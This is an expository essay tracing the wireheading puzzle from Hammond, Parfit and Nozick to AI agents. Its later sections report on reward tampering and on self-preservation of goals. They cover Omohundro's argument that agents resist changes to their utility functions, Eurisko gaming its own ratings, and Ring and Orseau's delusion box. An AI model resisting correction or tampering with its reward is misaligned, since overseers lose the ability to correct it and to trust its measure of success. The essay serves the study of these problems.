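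| Possible outcomes | Naive chooser | Sophisticated chooser | Chooser who can bind himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use; use and continue | Never use | Never use | Never use |
| Never use; use, then stop | Use, then stop | Use, then stop | Use, then stop |
| All three | Use and continue | Never use | Use, then stop |

No fixed ranking of the three outcomes produces the choices in the naive or the sophisticated chooser's column. The naive chooser ends up continuing when all three outcomes are possible, which would put continuing at the top of his ranking, yet he refuses when he can only refuse or continue. The sophisticated chooser refuses when all three are possible, which would put refusing at the top, yet he uses the drug when the supply is certain to run out. The possibility of continuing changes his decision even though he never continues. Only the man who can bind himself always chooses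 according to his original ranking.

Hammond proved that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices are coherent if and only if they coincide. In the table they differ only when all three outcomes are possible, but that is enough to make both incoherent. Although the sophisticated chooser is incoherent in Hammond's sense, he is still dynamically consistent because he carries out the plan he made.

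Changing tastes do not always have this effect. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which a consumer with changing tastes makes the same plan whether she is naive or sophisticated, and one unchanging utility function represents that plan. In such cases, someone who saw only her purchases could not tell that her tastes had changed.

Some economists preferred to explain addiction without any change of taste. In the "rational addiction" models that followed work by George Stigler and Gary Becker in 1977, a person with one fixed utility function considers how using a drug now will affect how much they enjoy it later. Yuengert, an economist at Pepperdine University, credits these models with modest success but objects that they can't explain why addicts limit their own options. Someone with one fixed ranking of options can ignore those they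 don't want, so they have no reason to go to any trouble to remove them. A smoker who flushes her cigarettes seems to expect a later self who will disagree with her.

Hammond says in *Rationality in Economics* that there are in effect two agents, one before the addiction and an "entirely different" one after it. That would explain why one ranking does not fit both. The sophisticated chooser may be incoherent without ever having made a mistake.

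The naive, sophisticated and binding strategies count as failures or successes only by the ranking the man had before he started. Hammond's example does not settle how the addict would rank never having started, because by then he can no longer choose it. If he would rank it last, the naive chooser has ended up with the outcome he now thinks best, though he once ranked it worst, and he pities the sophisticated man who refused. The sophisticated chooser uses his later ranking to predict what he will do, but not to judge whether the result is good.

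### Parfit's addictive drug

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked which life would be best for a person, whether or not that person would choose it. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he examined desire satisfactionism, the view that someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. He first set aside desires that are not about one's own life. For example, if I meet a sick stranger, hope that he recovers and never hear of him again, his recovery does not make my life go better.

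Parfit then imagined injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. Parfit will give you all the supplies you need. The injections do not feel good or bad either, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you will always regret it, but these wishes are much weaker than the morning desire.

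Parfit called a theory "summative" if it measures how well a life goes by adding up the person's fulfilled desires and subtracting the unfulfilled ones, with stronger desires counting for more. If your morning desire for the drug has strength 100 and your wish not to be an addict has strength 2, the drug adds 98 to the total each day, even if the unfulfilled wish counts again every day. The theory implies that Parfit has done you a favour, which is hard to believe, since you gain only a need and the means to meet it.

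Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, gives a more exact rule that multiplies the strength of each desire by how long it lasts. If you wait half an hour before each injection, the fulfilled desire contributes 50. The wish not to be an addict lasts through 16 waking hours and subtracts 32, so you gain 18 a day. If you inject after three minutes, the desire contributes only 5 and you lose 27 a day. On this rule, the drug benefits you only if you are slow to take it. That seems no more plausible than the simpler count, because the extra minutes of wanting do not feel like anything.

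A hedonist avoids the problem, because the drug gives no pleasure. A desire theorist could try ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have. Parfit rejected this because someone in agony has an intense desire for the agony to stop and would rather not have that desire. If the desire did not count, being in agony could not be bad for them.

Parfit favoured counting only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. A preference for a life without addiction is global, whereas a desire for this morning's injection is local. You have already taken the mornings into account in forming the global preference, and you hold it both before and after the injection, so the global theory implies that the drug makes your life worse.

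Parfit used the same idea to compare fifty excellent years with an endless life that is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. If each of those days adds even a little value, the endless life eventually has the higher total. Parfit thought it likely that he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he had, and he saw this as another reason not to judge a life by adding up the value of its parts.

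### A drug that changes global preferences too

The reply works because you have the same global preference with or without the drug. Parfit wrote that in countless cases someone would globally prefer one life "whichever way his actual life went". But a chemist could change the drug so that, once you had taken it, you would be delighted to be an addict and think that a life without injections would be a poor one. Your global preference would then depend on whether you took the drug.

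Parfit considered a similar conflict on a smaller scale. He could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would not regret either choice. If only the preferences he ended up with counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore compared the strength of the preferences he would have in each case. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading gives him the better evening.

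This is reasonable for an evening at home, but it gives the wrong result for the improved drug. Suppose that if you refused the drug, you would be glad of your choice with a strength of 6, and if you took it, you would be glad with a strength of 10. The comparison favours the drug, and if it did not, the chemist could increase the dose until it did. Parfit turned to global preferences because strong artificial desires should not make a life better merely by being strong, and comparing global preferences by strength brings back the same problem.

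Even if he required the preferences to be well informed, the delighted addict might meet that requirement, since she may know everything about the drug and the life she gave up. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* makes the general point that a fully informed person can coherently change what they want for its own sake.

We could also disregard preferences that come from a drug, but we would then have to explain why an injection discredits a preference when the thrifty upbringing Strotz describes does not. Even a good explanation would not remove the problem, because people's values also change in ordinary ways. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve excludes changes that result from coercion or damaged reasoning. He imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would come to care about success in finance and lose his appreciation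 of art. On a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), Paul rates his life as a struggling artist at 0.8 and life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1.

Current-preference evaluation scores every possible future by the preferences a person has when choosing. Business school then scores 0.3 and the alternative 0.8, so going would make Paul worse off. Future-preference evaluation scores each future by the preferences he would have in it. Business school then scores 1 and the alternative still scores 0.8, so going would make him better off. Later proofs about self-modifying programs also depend on which method the program uses.

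Voorhoeve finds a serious problem with each method. Future-preference evaluation gives no weight to Paul's wish to keep his values, and counts it as progress whenever he comes to want things that are easier to get. Under current-preference evaluation, Paul the banker would be judged worse off for the rest of his life by standards he no longer accepts. A time-weighted average has some of both faults. If Paul had an artist's values for 30 years and a banker's for 10, the average could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would benefit him even though he now sees no value in them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew later developed a different way of weighting the preferences of past, present and future selves.

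Parfit also discussed objective list theories, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. He used John Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in mathematics but prefers to count the blades of grass in different lawns. If the list includes knowledge and the development of one's abilities, a drug that turned a mathematician into a contented grass-counter would harm him. This answer is firm, but it requires denying that his preferences, before or after the drug, decide what is good for him.

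The two evaluations also disagree about the happiness pill. In the earlier numerical example, current-preference evaluation favours refusing by 6.6 to 4.6. Future-preference evaluation seems to favour the pill by 10 to 6.6, since the taker would then care only about pleasure. But the 10 and the 6.6 come from different utility functions, and neither fixes a common unit. This is Strotz's difficulty about comparing different people. Voorhoeve's scale supplies a unit by assigning 1 to the best outcome under each set of preferences, but then a pill that makes someone want only what she is about to get always scores 1.

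A reward-maximiser also avoids this difficulty, like Voorhoeve's hedonist, whose favourite food changes from fish to steak but who can still judge every dinner by the pleasure it gives.

Someone with other values can foresee the change perfectly and still not know what to do. If the pill is permanent, she has no later decision to get wrong, so a sophisticated chooser has nothing to avoid. She knows she would be glad to have taken it. She could treat that gladness as a reason to take the pill, or she could regard it as part of the damage, as Yudkowsky regarded the joy of simulated discovery.

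## 1974 to 2000: Nozick's experience machine and the argument from refusal

Parfit's drug gives people a new desire and the means to satisfy it. Nozick's experience machine, proposed ten years earlier, does not change their desires but replaces the world they experience. A user who wants to write a great novel still wants to write one, and comes to believe that she has.

In the 1974 version, the user enters for life and chooses her experiences from a library that businesses have compiled by studying other people's lives. She chooses two years of experiences at a time, then leaves the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Nozick added that other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after them.

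The user leaves Nozick's machine every two years, and would then learn that her friends and achievements were imaginary. This gives people a reason to refuse that a hedonist can accept, because it is about how the life would feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 9% of the people who refused this version in Weijers's study said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

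When Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), he dropped the compulsory breaks and asked whether readers would enter for the rest of their lives. He did not object to a short visit, which might be instructive or harmlessly pleasant. He specified that the question was whether life inside the machine would be the best life possible, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

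The later book also argues that people care about more than their total happiness. Suppose one life has happiness levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four successive periods, and another has 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both total 20, so a reward-maximiser that adds up happiness is indifferent between them. Nozick thought most people would prefer the rising life, even if the falling one had a slightly higher total. This preference counts against simple addition, but a hedonist could give weight to the order of pleasures and still hold that only experience matters. The machine is meant to rule out that reply too, since it can supply pleasures in any order.

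### Three reasons for refusing, and two more machines

Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the tank. One is that people want to do certain things, and often want the experience only because they want to do the thing itself. This resembles Butler's claim that the pleasure of eating depends on an appetite for food.

Another reason to refuse is that people want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thought that someone who had floated in a tank for years would be neither brave nor kind nor witty, and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". This seems exaggerated. If the machine let its user make decisions, and she ran into a simulated fire to save a child she believed was real, it would be odd to deny that she was brave. And if plugging in were literally suicide, refusing to do it would not count against hedonism. Ben Bramble (2016), in an article also called *The Experience Machine*,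 notes that a machine that killed its users would give them no pleasure, so hedonism would not recommend it.

Nozick's remaining reason for refusing is that the machine limits people to a world no deeper than human beings can make. He used this to explain why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a route to a deeper reality. This reason will not persuade someone who expects to find no deeper reality, though that person may still refuse for other reasons.

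He then imagined machines that would supply what the experience machine lacked. One of them, the transformation machine, would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, as long as they remained themselves. If people refused the experience machine only because they wanted to be brave or kind, they could use the transformation machine first and then plug in. Nozick was sure they would not do this, and concluded that something matters besides people's experiences and what they are like.

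Perhaps people also want to make a difference to the world, so Nozick imagined a result machine that would produce any result its user would have produced, including her share of any joint effort. Suppose a doctor wants to cure malaria. The transformation machine makes her a brilliant scientist, the result machine produces the cure, and the experience machine makes her feel that she discovered it. The only thing she lacks is having discovered it herself. Nozick found it most disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us, and suggested that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

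The doctor's case is less clear than that of the tank. If she refused the result machine to find the cure herself, people would die while she worked, and most of us would think her vain. The result machine is repellent mainly when the result matters little apart from who achieves it, as with climbing a mountain. So people do not always value doing something themselves above getting it done, and Nozick did not say how much weight they give to doing it themselves.

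### From what people want to what is good for them

In 1974 Nozick concluded that something matters to people besides their experiences. The philosopher Fred Feldman, whose reading Bramble discusses, took this to be a claim about psychology, because the original passage never mentions well-being. On this reading, if people ultimately desired only pleasure, as psychological hedonism claims, and believed the machine would give them the most, they would want to plug in, so those who refuse are a counterexample.

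Hedonists can reply that people refuse to plug in because they want to avoid the unpleasant thought of doing so. Nozick answered that a few moments of distress are trivial beside a lifetime of bliss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people put off going to the dentist for equally poor reasons, so the reply may explain some refusals, but it does not explain why people find the thought distressing. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, argues that people who feel anxious about plugging in already want more than a life of artificial experiences.

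Most philosophers have used the machine against prudential hedonism, which is a different target. One version of their argument is deductive. Most people care about reality as well as how their lives feel, so reality matters, and therefore is part of what makes a life good for the person living it. Silverstein shows that "matters" changes meaning halfway through. If it matters to me whether it rains today, I have hopes that depend on the weather, but it does not follow that dry weather is good for me in itself. The argument is invalid without a further premise linking what people care about to what is good for them.

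That premise is hard to justify, because people care about many things even when doing so makes their own lives worse. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being*, gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He gets what he wants, but we admire him because he gave up his own good for theirs. If getting what he valued made his life better for him, his act would start to look merely prudent. Kawall also doubts that people object to the machine itself, since most would turn down a happier and more productive life in the real world if they could never see their family and friends again.

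The better version of the argument is an inference to the best explanation, from the fact that so many people value reality for its own sake to the conclusion that reality is good for them. This version allows that people can value the wrong things, but its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Silverstein imagines cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, gets no enjoyment from it, and refuses a cure. The addictive chemical explains this nearly universal desire much better than any value in smoking does.

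How strongly refusal counts against hedonism depends on how likely people would be to refuse if hedonism were true. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to hedonism and 50% to the view that reality is also good for people. She thinks there is a 90% chance that most people will refuse the machine if reality is good for them, and a 20% chance if hedonism is true. When she learns that most people do refuse, her probability that reality is good for them rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If she had instead put the chance of refusal under hedonism at 80%, it would rise only to about 53%. Critics have therefore looked for causes of refusal that would operate whichever view is true, such as fear of a malfunction or status quo bias.

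Bramble thinks this debate gives refusal too large a role. On his reading, Nozick relied on readers to find it obvious that plugging in would not be best for a person. Hedonism implies that it would be best, so hedonism is false. This argument is valid, and asking people whether they would plug in only helps them see that the first premise is true. A hedonist has to deny that premise, perhaps by arguing that fear or disgust makes it seem true, or deny that hedonism recommends the machine.

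Feldman's "truth-adjusted" hedonism takes the second course by giving less weight to pleasures that people take in things that are false. If such pleasures count for half, a life in the machine with 10 units of pleasure is worth 5, less than a real life with 6. But a hedonist who accepts this concedes most of what Nozick wanted, since two lives that feel exactly the same can then differ in value.

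### Silverstein on where desires come from

Silverstein defends hedonism in its ordinary form. He accepts that people care about things other than happiness. To explain how they came to do so, he draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who hold that people learn to want things for their own sake because those things have made them happy. A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it, and end up wanting to do it even when it no longer makes her happy.

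Silverstein also draws on Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism. Pursuing happiness directly usually fails, so experience weakens people's desire for happiness and strengthens their desires for friendship and independence, which tend to bring it. Silverstein thinks people become attached to reality in the same way, after repeatedly finding that deception leads to suffering. In the machine, however, deception never hurts anyone, and people who aim directly at happiness get it. He concludes that people recoil from the machine because they are relying on attitudes that serve them well everywhere else.

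Silverstein explicitly accepts Brandt's point that past pleasure can produce a desire for something else, such as knowledge or the welfare of one's children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore not quite fair in objecting that his argument depends on psychological hedonism, which the refusals seem to refute.

Suppose a girl grows fond of a dog because it is fun to play with. Years later the dog falls ill, and she wants it to recover. A pill that made her believe it had recovered would bring her great relief, but it would not give her what she wants, even though pleasure explains how she came to want it. In the same way, someone whose love of truth began in pleasure can now want truth more than pleasure, so Silverstein's account gives no support to psychological hedonism.

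Silverstein's theory is more useful to prudential hedonism. If past pleasures would have taught people to refuse the machine whether or not reality is good for them, their refusal is weaker evidence that it is. In the calculation above, this means moving from 20% towards 80%. How far to move is a question for psychology, as Silverstein says. His theory suggests that people who have mostly found the truth painful should be less attached to it. But such people would also have more to gain from the machine, so it would be hard to tell why they were willing to use it.

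Silverstein goes further and argues that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself, because this best explains why all our desires lead back to it. This step is much weaker. If natural selection gave animals pleasure because pleasure led them to food and mates, the same reasoning would make reproduction the only good. Bramble asks which intuitions about well-being we can trust if desires distort them, since the intuition that pleasure is good might be distorted too. He also finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. Silverstein's theory does not explain this report, though one person's report is weak evidence.

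### Whether a choice can test a theory of well-being

Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment can't support or refute any theory of well-being, whatever people choose. Their preferences are relevant only if desire satisfactionism is true, meaning that people's lives go well when their preferences are satisfied. Desire satisfactionists therefore can't use the thought experiment to prove their theory, and nobody else has reason to accept it as a test.

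This is a good objection to anyone who repairs the deductive argument by adding that people are better off when they get what they want. The inference to the best explanation does not need that premise. People's liking for ripe fruit is some evidence that it is nourishing, even though liking it does not make it nourishing. In 1989 Nozick similarly held that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He did not prove this, but it shows that he was not assuming a preference theory.

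However, a preference is poor evidence about well-being if it is about something else. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, would refuse to plug in because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. Being assured that they would be all right would comfort her little. She suspects that this knowledge is good for her, but she is fairly sure she would want it even if it were not. To use her refusal against hedonism, we would have to know whether it came from a concern for her own well-being. But we can't sort her reasons without already having a theory of well-being, and a hedonist would reject any theory that counted knowledge as part of well-being.

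Some philosophers trust introspection more. James Griffin said that he would choose reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it was nobler or morally better. Silverstein replies that people judge lives by several standards at once and may be unable to tell which one caused their reaction. A life in the tank can look wasted or unattractive and still go well for the person who lives it.

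Hawkins also points out that hedonism implies that life in a perfect machine is the best life there is. Someone can reject that claim and still think the machine better than a great many real lives. So her students don't answer Nozick when they say, as many do, that the machine would be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum.

To avoid the problems with choice, Hawkins adapts an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at 100. Scientists take her twin, Polly, at birth and connect her to a machine that gives her exactly the experiences Molly has. Polly also dies content at 100. A hedonist must say their lives were equally good for them. Nobody in the story decides whether to plug in, and the machine has already worked perfectly, so neither fear of a malfunction nor attachment to one's present life should affect how we judge the two lives.

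The twin example also has drawbacks. Molly helped real people and Polly did not, so we may prefer Molly's life on moral grounds. Bramble thinks that using twins weakens Nozick's case, because it is much easier to believe that the twins' lives went equally well than that someone halfway through life would do best to enter a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the question is which life to choose, even a hedonist with any doubt about the theory should choose Molly's, because it offers contact with reality without any loss of pleasure.

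If Polly's life was worse, we still need to say what it lacked. Hawkins separates the facts of a life from the person's knowledge of them. Suppose Polly wants a charity she has founded to succeed. A desire theorist asks only whether it does, while someone who thinks knowledge is what matters asks whether she knows the truth about it, even if the truth is disappointing.

| What happens to the charity | Does Polly know? | If getting what she wants matters | If knowledge matters |
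|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeds | Yes | Better | Better |
| It succeeds | No | Better | Worse |
| It fails | Yes | Worse | Better |
| It fails | No | Worse | Worse |

In the machine, most of Polly's important desires are in the bottom row. There is no real charity, and she never finds out. Both theories count this as a loss, so someone convinced that Molly had the better life has a reason to reject hedonism but not yet a reason to choose one theory over the other. The middle rows would separate the two theories, but Polly's case does not fall there.

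### People who want to plug in

Many philosophers thought that the machine was a problem for hedonism but not for desire satisfactionism, because most people want real friends and real achievements, and plugging in would frustrate those desires. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also a serious problem for desire satisfactionism.

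Their first objection closely resembles the one against hedonism. Some people want to plug in. Greg Stock thought simulated discovery would be more fun than real science. If a man like him wants only enjoyable experiences, desire satisfactionism implies that the machine is best for him. Bramble finds this hard to accept. He thinks we tend to see such people as making a mistake, and not merely a mistake about their own preferences.

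A desire theorist could accept that the machine would be best for someone who has thought about it and wants nothing else. This is easier to believe than that it would be best for everyone. People who feel that this person is missing something may be imagining how much they would miss it themselves. But a desire theorist who explains the feeling away like this must let the hedonist try the same explanation in Nozick's original case.

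Lowe and Stenberg also ask whether someone who accepts desire satisfactionism should want to form a desire to plug in. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires, and the real world will satisfy six of them. If she could exchange them for ten desires about her own experiences, the machine would satisfy all ten. Under a theory that counts satisfied desires, it seems she should make the exchange and then enter the tank. In a later thought experiment, there is no tank, and a machine changes people's desires to fit the world as it is.

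Under current-preference evaluation, she could refuse the exchange because she now wants to write a real novel and would no longer care about doing so after the exchange. But she would then be ranking the two lives by desires that she would lose within minutes in one of them.

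## 2007 to 2012: The puzzle moves to artificial agents

In a 2007 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls telling Greg Stock that he would make sure never to take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. He accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness is their only reason for doing it. He argues that for every value to reduce to happiness, happiness would have to be the only consequence that counted, not just a factor in most decisions or even the most important consequence of every decision.

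That is a demanding standard, but someone can fail it and still take the pill. In the earlier numerical example, a person who gives pleasure a weight of 0.9 and achievement 0.1 values something besides happiness, yet she takes the pill because it scores 9.1 and refusing scores 6.1. Yudkowsky's argument therefore explains how a person could refuse, but whether someone does depends on how much the other things matter to them.

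Yudkowsky does not value things that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed, empty room. But he would refuse to enter a holodeck, the simulated world of *Star Trek*, even if he could take a pill to forget that he was in one. Forgetting would spare him any distress inside, so he is not refusing because life there would feel worse. He also cares whether people reach their situation by their own efforts or because someone secretly arranged it, even if they would never find out.

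### Whether it makes sense to value anything else

A blogger argued the opposite in an online discussion in 2011. The blogger had collected every argument against wireheading they could find and found none of them plausible. They could not understand what people meant by "valuing" anything except enjoyable feelings, and compared it to having a funny sensation and deciding that it is the Holy Ghost. In the blogger's view, people imagine some state of the world, have a feeling about it, and mistake the feeling for caring about the state itself. If the blogger wanted something and then didn't enjoy getting it, they would conclude that they had wrongly predicted they would enjoy it, not that they had valued it for its own sake.

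This is a possible way to live, but it does not fit everyone, because wanting and liking are different. The online essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* adds that the brain's pathways for the two overlap a good deal, which would explain why people so easily confuse wanting with liking.

Another participant replied with the example of a paperclip maximiser. This imaginary program lists the actions open to it, uses its model of the world to predict how many paperclips each would produce, and picks the action with the highest number. One possible action is to edit the model so that it predicts a billion paperclips. Another is to run a factory that would produce 1,000. The program evaluates both actions with its current model, which predicts that the edit would produce no paperclips, so it runs the factory.

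The blogger answered that this depends on how the program works. A simpler program might behave like a thermostat and do whatever raises an internal reading. It would compare a reading of 1,000 with a reading of a billion and edit the reading to get the higher number. The blogger thought that people were more likely to have this simpler design, because they learn from reward and punishment. The blogger also thought that people often make up reasons for their choices afterwards.

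The paperclip example shows that it makes sense to value something outside one's own mind, since one can describe a simple program that does it, but it doesn't show that people work this way. To argue that they do, the other participant pointed out that many people say they don't want to be wireheads. This is at least some evidence about what they want, even if introspection is unreliable. The blogger's argument from learning also has a gap, since a desire that began in pleasure can outlast the pleasure, as with Silverstein's philosophy student.

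### Why an agent would protect its goal

The paperclip program keeps an accurate model because a false one would lead to fewer paperclips. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) had already applied similar reasoning to goals, arguing that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. An agent's reason to protect its goal is just as practical, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it.

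Omohundro's standard example is a robot that cares only about winning games of chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argues that it would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. For example, it might expect to win 1,000 games of chess next year with its present goal, but 600 games of chess and 900 of checkers with the new one. The second outcome is worth 1,500 under the new goal, but the robot judges it by its present goal, under which it is worth only 600.

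With future-preference evaluation, the robot would compare 1,000 with 1,500 and accept the change. Omohundro's argument therefore works only for agents that use current-preference evaluation, a condition that later theorems made exact. He had good reason to expect such agents, since there is no obvious reason for a program that plans by predicting chess wins to count something else when a plan changes its own code.

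For some agents, keeping a goal matters more than survival. Bostrom observes that software can copy itself, so losing one copy may matter little to it if another carries on with the same goal. If someone changes the goal, the program survives but works towards something else. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro imagines an arsonist who gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. Nozick's description of plugging in as a kind of suicide makes more sense for an agent that cares about its projects and not about its own continued existence.

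There are exceptions, in which an agent has reason to change its own goals. One of its goals may be about the goals themselves. Omohundro gives the deliberately odd example of a system that wants its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible. Bostrom gives a more familiar example, an agent that wants to become one motivated by compassion. A person with that wish might welcome a preference pill. An agent might also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never be needed. Or it might start to value revenge for its own sake and let its enemies know, to deter attacks.

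Outside pressure can also give a system reason to change its goals. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a criminal one might adopt law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. If the chess robot's owner were about to scrap it, it would agree to play checkers too, because 600 games of chess are better than none. A father might take a pill that ended his wish to see his children if that was the only way to pay for their medical treatment. He would be acting on his present love for them, as he would by refusing the pill in ordinary circumstances.

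### The counter in the chess robot

An agent that protects its goal can still wirehead if the goal is to increase a reading. Omohundro supposes that the chess robot records its wins in a memory register. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", the robot can add to the register without playing chess. He compares this to the rat pressing its lever. If the function depends on games actually won, adding to the register does not increase the robot's utility.

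He used the same distinction to explain why people are vulnerable to drugs. Suppose chess machines had evolved without being able to change their own memory. A machine that tried to raise the counter would have played just as well as one that tried to win, so selection could easily have produced the first kind. The difference would appear only when the machine gained access to its memory. People gained similar access when they discovered drugs and electrodes.

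Omohundro also gave a real example, Eurisko, a learning program from 1976 that rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating just by searching for highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Nobody would suppose the rule enjoyed this or had any aim, so a system can corrupt its own measure of success without wanting anything.

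Omohundro's solution is to define the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world. This is hard to implement because a robot has no direct access to the world. It relies on a camera or a message to learn that it has won a game, and it could tamper with either.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what ideal agents would do if they could rewrite everything they observe.

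In their model, the agent acts, the environment sends back an observation, and the two go on taking turns. The record of actions and observations so far is the history *h*. A utility function *u* gives every history a number, usually from 0 to 1. The agent calculates the value *V* of a history, and of taking an action *a* after it, as follows:

*V*(*h*) = *c*(*h*) × *u*(*h*) + the highest *V*(*ha*) for any action *a*

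*V*(*ha*) = the sum, over all possible observations *o*, of P(*o* given *ha*) × *V*(*hao*)

Here *c*(*h*) is a weight that depends on how far ahead the history lies. The first line adds the utility of this step to the value of the best next action. The second line averages over what the agent might observe after an action. Suppose one action yields a utility of 0.2 now and makes 0.9 available at the next step, while another yields 0.5 both times. With equal weights and no later steps, the agent compares 1.1 with 1.0 and picks the first action, giving up some utility now for more later.

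The probabilities come from the agent's beliefs about which computer program could be generating its observations. Ring and Orseau based the design on Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives shorter programs a higher probability and that no real computer could run. They chose agents of this kind because only these can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, so poor reasoning can't explain the results.

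Ring and Orseau then added the delusion box, a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At first it passes on every observation unchanged, but the agent can rewrite the program as part of any action. A robot that tapes a photograph over its camera has built a crude delusion box. They considered four agents, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

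| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use |

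### When the reward agent uses the box

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward and is initially uncertain whether there is a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let *r* be its average reward per step if the box exists but the agent does not use it.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 per step if the box exists. Even if it gets nothing otherwise, trying is worth at least P. If it doesn't try, it gets *r* in the worlds that contain a box. Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum reward of 1 in all other worlds, so not trying is worth at most P*r* + (1 − P), which equals 1 − P(1 − *r*). The agent will therefore use the box if

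P > 1 − P(1 − *r*)

P(2 − *r*) > 1

P > 1/(2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If *r* is 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already earns a lot has less to gain, so it has to be more certain that the box exists.

These figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about leaving it alone. If the agent expected an average reward of *r* in every world for leaving the box alone, and no reward after a failed attempt, it would try the box whenever P was above *r*, so the thresholds would be 0.5 and 0.9. If a failed attempt did not reduce its reward, it would try at any probability above zero. It can also explore until it is almost certain that the box exists.

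The reward agent never changes its goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version is better. It would not prevent an agent from using the box either, as Ring and Orseau note, because using the box is better by the standard of reward.

### The other three agents

A goal-seeking agent can fake success just as a reward-seeking one can, because Ring and Orseau define its goal entirely in terms of observations. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose its goal is to see three particular views from a mountain, and climbing there takes ten steps. Faking the views with the box takes three steps, so if P is the probability the agent gives to this working, using the box is worth at least P × 1/8. Climbing is worth at most 1/1,024. The agent therefore uses the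 box when P is above 8/1,024, which is less than 1%. It would always have some reason to fake the views unless climbing were just as quick.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correctly predicting what it will observe next. The real world is complicated, so the agent makes many mistakes while learning to predict it. In Ring and Orseau's framework, an ideal predictor that initially gives the truth a probability of 1 in 2^n makes roughly n errors while learning it. If the agent gave the exact workings of the world a probability of 1 in 2^1,000, it will make about 1,000 errors while learning them, but if it gave the existence of some kind of box a probability of 1 in 2^20, it will learn that the box exists after about 20 errors. It can then program the box to show the same thing forever and make no more errors.

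The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date. It learns most from observations it did not expect. It learns nothing new about the outside world from output it has programmed into the box, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this type of agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

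That recommendation goes too far. The agent avoids the box because fake observations are uninformative, and it doesn't care about anyone's welfare. An endless series of coin tosses might suit it well, since each toss rules out about half the remaining possibilities. Yudkowsky wanted both a real discovery and someone to enjoy it, and this agent would ignore the enjoyment.

Ring and Orseau compare the box with human drug use. The reward agent only has to alter one number, so it can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. They think this more closely resembles human drug users. A person on a mood pill is more like the reward agent, and a person on an experience pill more like the goal-seeking one.

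Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The claim about the reward agent is the most secure because it needs little more than the inequality above. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker because they argue it for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

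### Why the reward agent tries to survive

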